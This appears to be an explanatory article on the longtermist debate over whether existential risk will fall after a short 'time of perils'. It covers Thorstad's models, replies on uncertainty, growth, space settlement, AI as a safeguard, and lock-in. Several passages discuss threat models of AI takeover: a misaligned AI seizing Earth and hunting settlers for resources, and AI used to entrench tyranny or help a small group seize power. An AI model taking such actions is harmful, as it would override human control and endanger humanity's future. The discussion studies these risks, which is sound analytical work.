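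| Post-peril risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 1 in 10,000 | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

The perilous period has to be short and the later risk very low. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, the chance of getting through is about 1 in 70,000, so it hardly matters how safe the world would be afterwards. *High risk, low reward* compares two people who each face a 20 percent chance of dying every day. It makes sense for the one who faces it for only a weekend, and can expect a long life afterwards, to spend heavily on surviving until Monday, while the one who faces it for a year would do better to enjoy the time left.

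Ord could accept all of this, since he already expects a short Precipice and sets a strict standard for existential security. When the perilous period is short, the formula also fits the ordinary intuition that reducing risk matters more when the risk is higher. With two perilous centuries and a later risk of 0.1 percent, a 10 percent cut is worth 16v to someone who puts the present risk at 20 percent, but only about 2v to someone who puts it at 2 percent. With twenty perilous centuries the order reverses, at 0.4v and 1.4v, so pessimism undermines the case for reducing risk only if the danger lasts a long time.

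The model also leaves out the option of ending the perilous period sooner, which Ord cares about. By the same arithmetic, shortening that period from three centuries to two would be worth about 127v, eight times as much as the 10 percent cut.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall in the required way. Pessimists think it is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will be more powerful still. Unless they have a separate reason to expect the danger to pass, their argument suggests that it will grow.

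### Uncertainty about later risk

Several replies dispute the assumption that post-peril risk is a single constant number. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The average risk is about 0.5 percent, which gives a future worth about 200v. But the futures at those two risks are worth 99v and 9,999v, an average of about 5,000v. Using the average risk in the formula therefore understates the expected value of the future by a factor of about 25, because nearly all of that value comes from the lower-risk case.

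A constant risk also implies near certainty that humans won't survive in the very long run. Even at a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, the probability of lasting a billion years starts with more than 400 zeros after the decimal point. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humans surviving that long.

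Thorstad responded in an online discussion of his paper that humanity has a real chance of lasting for ever only if the risk keeps falling, and falls fast, and that somebody has to explain why it would. It is fair to demand that explanation from people who assert that the risk will fall, but the reply from uncertainty only requires not ruling out that it will.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that Thorstad's conclusion holds only if the probability of ever getting the risk close to zero is itself close to zero. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that the risk will stay at 20 percent for ever, and gives a 1 percent chance to two perilous centuries followed by a risk of one in a million. In the second case, a 10 percent cut in risk is worth about 16,000v, or 160v after multiplying by the 1 percent chance. The Simple Model gives 0.1v, so almost all the value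 of the cut comes from a possibility the person thinks very unlikely.

Thorstad concedes that even a one-in-a-million credence in a strong enough version of the hypothesis can produce astronomical value, but he argues that each discount still matters. If the best longtermist project looks 10^15 times better than the best alternative, a credence of one in 100,000 reduces that to 10^10. Doubts about the moral theory might reduce it another tenfold, and the possibility that the future will be bad might do so again. That still leaves an advantage of a hundred million, so the illustration does not threaten the longtermist case very much. However, the last doubt could weaken the case more than he allows, because prolonging a future that is bad on balance makes things worse.

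His better answer is that the form of the hypothesis matters. Suppose the risk falls to one in a million but returns to 20 percent in one century out of every hundred. The safe future is then worth at most about 500v instead of a million v, and the 10 percent cut about 8v instead of 16,000v. Credence that the risk will fall therefore matters little unless it is credence that the risk will stay low through every new technology and every reckless government.

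### One dangerous transition

The model assigns the same, independent risk to each perilous century. Some of Thorstad's readers objected that much of the risk may come from a single event. One compared it to putting up a sail, where the sailor might fall overboard but only has to do it once. If we don't know when the event will happen, every century for a long time carries some risk, but the total never exceeds the risk of that one event.

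Suppose that building the first AI systems smarter than humans carries a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, and that nothing else threatens us. Our chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 80 percent, whether we build them in 2030 or twenty centuries from now. If we instead faced a 20 percent risk in each of twenty centuries, our chance would be about 1 percent. In Thorstad's formula, the transition amounts to a perilous period of one century. If the risk in each later century is 0.1 percent, the 10 percent cut is worth 20v.

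Another reader answered that nuclear weapons have not worked like this. They arrived once, but the danger has remained, rising and falling with world politics. The defender of the sail comparison agreed about nuclear weapons but said AI is different. Even so, calling a danger a transition doesn't show that safety follows it. Ord's estimates for everything except AI combine to about 9 percent a century, and if that risk stayed constant, the future would be worth only about 10v. For it to be worth much more, getting safely through the arrival of AI would have to reduce the other dangers as well.

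### The odds before any evidence

Thorstad wrote that if we set aside every specific reason to expect a short perilous period, its probability might be less than one in a million, or even one in a billion. Under the hypothesis, risk was moderate for a long time, has recently risen, will soon drop to almost nothing, and will then stay there forever, a pattern that few things in nature follow.

One reader replied that the alternatives are just as odd. Humanity's long survival shows that the risk used to be low. If it has now jumped, it will either stay high or come down again, and it is hard to see why staying high should be 100,000 times more likely. The reader pointed out that individual people rarely face a one-in-five chance of death repeatedly. Someone who catches a dangerous infection usually either dies or recovers, and someone a gunman misses is soon about as safe as before. The reader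 also offered Thorstad a bet in which Thorstad would receive $1 but have to pay $2,000 if, within ten years, he came to think the hypothesis more likely than not.

But a third participant noted that if large changes in risk are rare, the most recent one probably won't reverse soon. The risk might also change at random, or rise and fall over very long periods. Besides, Thorstad doubts only that the risk will fall quickly and very far, not that it will ever fall. The reader who had offered the bet accepted much of this and conceded that it might lower the probability to between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000.

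That range is easier to defend than one in a billion, which would require extraordinary confidence about the course of history over thousands of years. The reply from small credences also still holds, since a 1 in 1,000 chance of gaining 16,000v is worth 16v. No general pattern in nature is likely to narrow the range much, because the danger comes from technology, and future technology depends on what people invent.

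MacAskill's argument about the hinge of history also relies on a low starting probability. If humanity lasts a million centuries, the chance that a given century is the most influential is one in a million before we look at the evidence, and he thinks the evidence for ours is too weak to overcome that. But his argument does not combine easily with Thorstad's. It assumes a vast future, which humanity can have only if existential risk becomes very low, so anyone who accepts that assumption already accepts much of what Thorstad doubts.

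### Rethink Priorities' models

In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities published two studies that extend Thorstad's model. In one of them, *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán measures time in years instead of centuries and compares 20 combinations of risk and growth. In one example, an action cuts the yearly risk of extinction by a ten-thousandth of its size for five years. If the risk and the value of a year stay constant, the action is worth about four hours of the world's present life. In a time of perils it is worth about three days, or about 55,000 years if value also grows with the cube of time, as it might if people settled space in every direction.

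Adding the time of perils multiplies the value by 18, and adding cubic growth multiplies it by a further six million. Growth added little value for the pessimist in the Simple Model because few people would live to benefit from it, but once the danger passes, it can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Thorstad doubts that such growth will happen, since demographers expect the human population to shrink and expanding in every direction would require a very single-minded civilisation.

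Muñoz Morán also allows for several perilous periods, which he calls great filters. After AI, for instance, humanity might have to escape a dying sun. Adding a second filter lowers the value of the five-year action by only about a fifth, because humanity has a four-in-five chance of surviving it. It would take a long series of such filters to make the value of the future small again.

The other study, Bernard's *Charting the precipice* (2023), is about how likely the hypothesis is. It lists 18 premises that may underlie the popular version, in which unaligned AI is the main danger and aligned AI ends it. Some concern the present risk, for example that aligned AI will be much harder to build than misaligned AI. Others concern safety afterwards, for example that aligned AI stays aligned indefinitely and that no bad actor ever controls it. The rest concern the value of the future, including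 that animals' lives will not be too bad, that we will not meet aliens, and that moral value adds up across lives.

If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 75 percent chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.56 percent. At 50 percent each, it would be 0.00038 percent. Multiplying the earlier gain of 16,000v by these probabilities gives expected gains of 90v and 0.06v, so a modest change in confidence about each premise determines whether the argument from small credences succeeds. Rethink Priorities concludes that a low credence in this version is reasonable, and that anyone who relies on it alone must be comfortable basing decisions on probabilities below 1 percent.

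Multiplying the credences probably understates how likely the hypothesis is. Bernard warns that the calculation is only an illustration and defends none of the credences. Many of the premises are correlated, since an AI system able to deal with every other danger could probably also stop a misaligned rival. Some premises may be unnecessary. The list also covers only the route to safety through AI, and any other route would add to the total probability.

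## The debate since 2022 over how the danger could end

For the time of perils to end, existential risk has to fall within a few centuries and then stay very low. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers whether growing wisdom, growing wealth or the settlement of space could bring this about, and concludes that none of them is strong enough. He sets AI aside in a footnote, although many defenders of the time of perils hypothesis rely on it most.

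### Wisdom

Ord treats humanity as a single agent in its infancy, which will grow up by acquiring "civilisational virtues" such as prudence, patience, compassion and unity. These virtues belong to civilisation as a whole, which can have qualities that its individual members lack. For example, giving future generations a formal voice in government could make humanity more patient even if the average person stayed just as impatient.

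Thorstad objects that Ord doesn't explain why these virtues should grow or how their growth would make the risk fall quickly, so he examines two of them himself. A unified humanity would care about everyone's safety, while a single country cares mainly about its own citizens. For a country with 5 percent of the world's population, unity would therefore make existential risk at most twenty times as important. (Thorstad writes that many countries are this large, but only India and China are, so the factor would be higher for most governments.) He considers this far too little. If the risk fell in proportion, from 20 percent a century to 1 percent, the future after the perilous period would be worth only 99 centuries.

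But the factor of twenty measures how much more a government would care about the risk, and the risk itself might fall by more than that. Countries build nuclear weapons largely because they fear one another, so uniting them would remove a cause of the danger as well as give government more reason to reduce it. However, a world government strong enough to end these rivalries could become a tyranny that nobody could overthrow.

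Thorstad accepts that reforms such as commissioners for future generations have drawn more attention to climate change. He doubts that they could persuade people to make great sacrifices for the distant future, since voters would probably reject a government much more patient than themselves. But if the risk is 1 in 6 per century, people have good reason to reduce it for their own sake and their children's. People would need unusual patience later, to keep funding protection once the risk had fallen to 1 in 1,000 and nobody alive remembered the danger.

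### Wealth

Thorstad has a higher opinion of an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner. Some economists believe that pollution rises as a country industrialises and then falls once it is rich enough, a pattern known as the environmental Kuznets curve. Richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose if the environment collapses. Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that existential risk could follow the same curve, and that we might be in a time of perils because we are advanced enough to destroy ourselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety.

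In his model, some people produce consumption goods and the rest produce safety. The risk at any time is

risk = δ × C^ε / H^β

where C is the output of consumption goods, H is the output of safety, and δ, ε and β are constants. If ε and β are equal, doubling both outputs leaves the risk unchanged, so society has to move workers into safety to reduce it. Aschenbrenner proves that under a range of conditions the best allocation does this fast enough to drive the risk towards zero. Faster growth then makes each year more dangerous but, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains, it may leave fewer dangerous years to get through. He also warns that if the risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and returns to research diminish rapidly, catastrophe may be unavoidable.

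Thorstad has two main objections. The first is that most pessimists worry about AI and engineered pathogens, which come from technological progress, not consumption. Technology also serves both sides of the economy, and research meant to make people safer can endanger them. For instance, a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it. The second is that societies do not allocate resources in the best way. Every country benefits when one reduces existential risk, so each prefers to leave the expense to others.

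Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, replaced the earlier model with one that they believe survives Thorstad's criticism. Risk now depends directly on technology:

risk = δ × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that society keeps. Society gives up the rest for safety, by banning dangerous processes or paying for things like pandemic detection. In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and x stays the same, the risk doubles. If society holds its consumption at the old level, x falls by half and the risk is multiplied by 2 × (1/2)², or 1/2. A society that keeps getting richer can therefore both consume more and become safer.

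If extra consumption loses its value to people quickly enough, the world will become safe enough that humanity has some chance of never suffering a man-made existential catastrophe. Otherwise, one is certain to happen eventually. In the simulation, the yearly risk is about 0.1 percent today and rises until about 2049, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving from now on.

The risk in this simulation falls much more slowly than in Thorstad's model. It eventually declines by 0.4 percent a year, halving about every 170 years, and takes more than a thousand years to fall to 0.1 percent a century. Humanity still has a good chance of surviving because the decline starts soon and never stops.

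The new model answers Thorstad's point about consumption, but it assumes that society can always make itself safe enough by consuming less, which his asteroid example calls into question. It also answers only part of the objection about allocation. The planner in the model can care very little about the distant future and still end up choosing safety. But a single planner acts for the whole world, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that bad enough policy could overturn their results.

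Competition is the hardest problem for this argument, because rich societies that can afford safety may not buy it while they are racing one another. In a forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one participant objected that fear of being conquered can drive countries to spend money on war and dangerous technology however rich they are. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model competition among AI developers. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner but can either raise or lower the risk of disaster.

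### Space settlement

Thorstad agrees with Sagan that settling other worlds would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, since such disasters are very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But natural hazards make up a tiny part of Ord's estimate of total risk. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a superintelligent machine could take control of the Earth and then "find itself stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning, since nothing travels faster than light, but building them would take many millennia.

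Ord largely agrees. He thinks some risks, including unaligned AI, are almost completely correlated across planets, so that whatever destroys one will probably destroy them all. This correlation matters more than the number of settlements. If ten settlements each had an independent 20 percent chance of destruction in a given century, the chance of losing all ten would be about one in ten million. If there were also a 5 percent chance of a hostile AI that could reach every settlement, the total risk would stay above 5 percent no matter how many settlements were added.

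Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, replies that the correlation need not be so strong. Misaligned AI and dangerous ideas can travel between planets as information, but somebody has to receive them. Some settlers would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to protect humanity from extinction, and might cut off contact. Rendall also thinks war between distant planets would usually be difficult and pointless. Humanity would still have a long future if only a few isolated settlements survived.

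One reader answered that a hostile AI could send a weapon. A present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, and a settlement there would be far more fragile than Earth. Rendall responded that defenders could see an attack coming and that neither people nor AI systems would have much reason to pursue hermits across the solar system. But an AI that wanted all available matter and energy would have a reason, and pessimists fear this kind of AI most.

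Isolation also requires settlements that can survive without supplies from Earth. The Space Review quotes Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and science writer, as saying that "Mars would make Antarctica look like Tahiti". According to the same publication, the political scientist Daniel Deudney regards settlement itself as an existential threat in the same category as nuclear war. Rendall's argument gives some reason to expect greater safety in the very long run, but it does little to show that the perilous period will be short.

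### AI as the way out

In his footnote, Thorstad describes the possibility that AI could end the danger by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks, but he does not pursue it because it raises too many questions for one paper. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of public arguments about AI, identified five speakers who argued that advanced AI was more likely to save humanity than to destroy it because it would protect against threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens.

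The researcher Carl Shulman has given one of the fullest versions. In a September 2022 comment reproduced in the EA Forum's *Time of perils*, he argues that existential risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He gives seven reasons, set out here beside Ord's estimates for the dangers they address:

| Shulman's reason | Main danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|---|
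| Wealth and technology protect people from natural disasters | Natural risks | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation stop biological threats | Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Technology protects neutral countries from nuclear winter | Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Cheap local production lets industry regrow | Collapse without recovery | No separate figure |
| Space settlements survive local disasters | Disasters on one planet | No separate figure |
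| Aligned AI blocks misaligned AI and other threats | Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Advanced technology keeps policies stable | The return of old dangers | No separate figure |

By Ord's estimates, protection from hostile AI and engineered pandemics would make the most difference. But that protection must last more than a few centuries, so the argument depends heavily on stable policies. Shulman gives the example of an AI police force that spends billions of years enforcing a treaty against war with weapons of mass destruction. He expects the world to keep changing until it happens to reach an arrangement that lasts.

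The sooner such an arrangement arrives, the more reassuring this is. Suppose each century carries a 1 in 6 chance of catastrophe and a 1 in 6 chance of reaching permanent safety, until one of them happens. Humanity then has an even chance of ending up safe. If the chance of reaching safety is only 1 in 60 per century, the chance of ending up safe falls to 1 in 11. Shulman's list makes it plausible that humanity could reach permanent safety, but his forecast also depends on safety arriving before catastrophe.

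Thorstad criticises this route in Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025). He points out that for humanity to survive a billion years, the average risk of extinction must be no higher than about one in a billion per year. He doubts that anyone could know so far in advance that the risk will be that low. He also says that most outsiders would find it "gag-inducingly counterintuitive" that superintelligent AI could foresee and prevent nearly every future risk.

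The reaction of outsiders is weak evidence about a technology nobody has built. Shulman's argument also doesn't require AI to foresee everything. A system that controlled the supply of dangerous materials and computer chips could stop many attacks without predicting any of them. Thorstad's point about time is harder to answer, because the system would have to keep its goals, and its power to act on them, through billions of years of repairs and replacements.

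Ord considers AI the most dangerous technology. His concern and the hope that AI could protect us both depend on AI becoming very powerful. An AI system able to overpower humanity could probably also detect a pathogen or stop a rival AI. If AI never becomes that powerful, as Thorstad suspects, much of the present danger disappears, but we would need some means other than AI to reduce Ord's remaining risks.

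The premise does not imply that rescue and disaster are equally likely. Defenders may have to stop every attack, because a single success may be enough for an attacker. Aligned AI could still have the advantage if it came first and had far more resources than its rivals, which is why the first very powerful systems matter so much.

Even a successful transition could be undone. In an example from the essay *Rerunning the Time of Perils*, humanity gets through the present danger, but a later disaster such as a nuclear war destroys so much that survivors have to develop advanced AI again. If there is a 10 percent chance of such a setback and the second attempt is as dangerous as the first, this adds 5/6 × 1/10 × 1/6, or about 1.4 percentage points, to Ord's 1 in 6. That is a small addition to the total risk, but the added risk from a particular cause can be large compared with its direct risk.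 If a nuclear war has a 5 percent chance of causing the setback and the second attempt carries a 10 percent risk, the extra 0.5 percentage points are five times Ord's direct estimate for nuclear war.

Matt Putz, who is more optimistic, replied that the survivors would soon learn that an earlier civilisation had reached something like AGI. This knowledge could change how they governed the technology and make the problem easier the second time. It might well make them more cautious, though it could also start a race to recover what had been lost.

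### Lock-in and the quality of survival

An AI police force able to enforce a peace treaty for billions of years could also enforce a dictator's orders for that long. *AI acceleration* recounts one such outcome, which Ord calls a "world in chains", in which a global totalitarian regime uses surveillance and indoctrination to make resistance impossible. Ord considers this kind of lock-in an existential catastrophe.

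The earlier calculation assumed that permanent stability and catastrophe are equally likely in each century. If half of all stable orders are tyrannies, the chance of a good outcome falls from 50 percent to 25. Thorstad's models leave this out because they count every existential catastrophe as an extinction. Becker objects that dangers such as nuclear war are political and that technology alone will not solve them. For example, AI might be able to enforce Shulman's treaty, but people would still have to decide its terms and who controls the police.

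Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, describes a shift towards worrying about this kind of outcome, especially a small group using AI to seize power. She gives several reasons. Alignment looks more promising than many people expected, because AI systems understand human wishes fairly well. AI has also progressed gradually enough for ambitious people to plan how to control it, but perhaps too fast for governments to adapt. She adds that the United States government has come to respect the separation of powers less.

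Hutchinson is unsure how far to follow the trend. Most attempts to shape the distant future fade within centuries, whereas extinction is clearly permanent. Many past dictatorships fell when the ruler died, and AI might make tyranny more durable, for example by keeping a dictator alive indefinitely. But new technology has often upset the balance of power, and AI will bring a great deal of it.

Ben Millwood, one of Hutchinson's readers, made a point like Thorstad's, that preventing extinction has a lasting effect only if the later risk is extremely low. People who expect such low risk often appeal to space settlement, but Millwood pointed out that settling space might preserve our ideas and social structures along with our species. Hutchinson could still reply that values may change while the species survives, but the conditions that would make humanity safe seem likely to make other things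 more permanent too.

MacAskill replied to Hutchinson that an AI takeover would probably not end the human species. Keeping some humans alive would require almost nothing from a powerful AI, and he thinks the species would have a more than 50 percent chance, perhaps 80, of lasting beyond 2100 after such a takeover. In his view, AI safety is about who guides the future, since AI would spread to the stars with or without humans. Part of the shift Hutchinson describes is therefore away from extinction, but not from existential risk in Ord's sense.

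MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, argues that if we avoided existential catastrophe, most of the work of making the future good would remain. He separates "surviving", the chance of avoiding a future with almost no value, from "flourishing", how good the future is if we survive. Suppose we have an 80 percent chance of surviving, and the future would then achieve 10 percent of the best feasible value. Making survival certain would add 20 percent of 10 percent, or 2 percent of the best feasible value. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 80 percent of the remaining 90 percent, or 72 percent, which is 36 times as much.

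These figures compare the size of two problems, not how much progress work on them could make. MacAskill concedes that flourishing is probably harder to improve, and he claims only that the two are in the same range of priority. The comparison also depends on his belief that most futures that look good to us would fall far short of what is possible. If he is right, existential security could preserve a mediocre future as effectively as a good one. He therefore recommends aiming for "viatopia", a condition in which existential risk is very low but many possible futures and moral views remain open. Such a society would need enough control to prevent catastrophe without giving anyone the power to decide everything else.

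In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad notes that high existential risk also lowers the value of other efforts to improve the distant future, because the improvements can be expected to last for less time. On the Simple Model, with a 20 percent risk each century, doubling the value of every future century would add only four centuries' worth of value at today's level. The case for improving the long-term future instead of preventing extinction therefore still depends on the danger ending.
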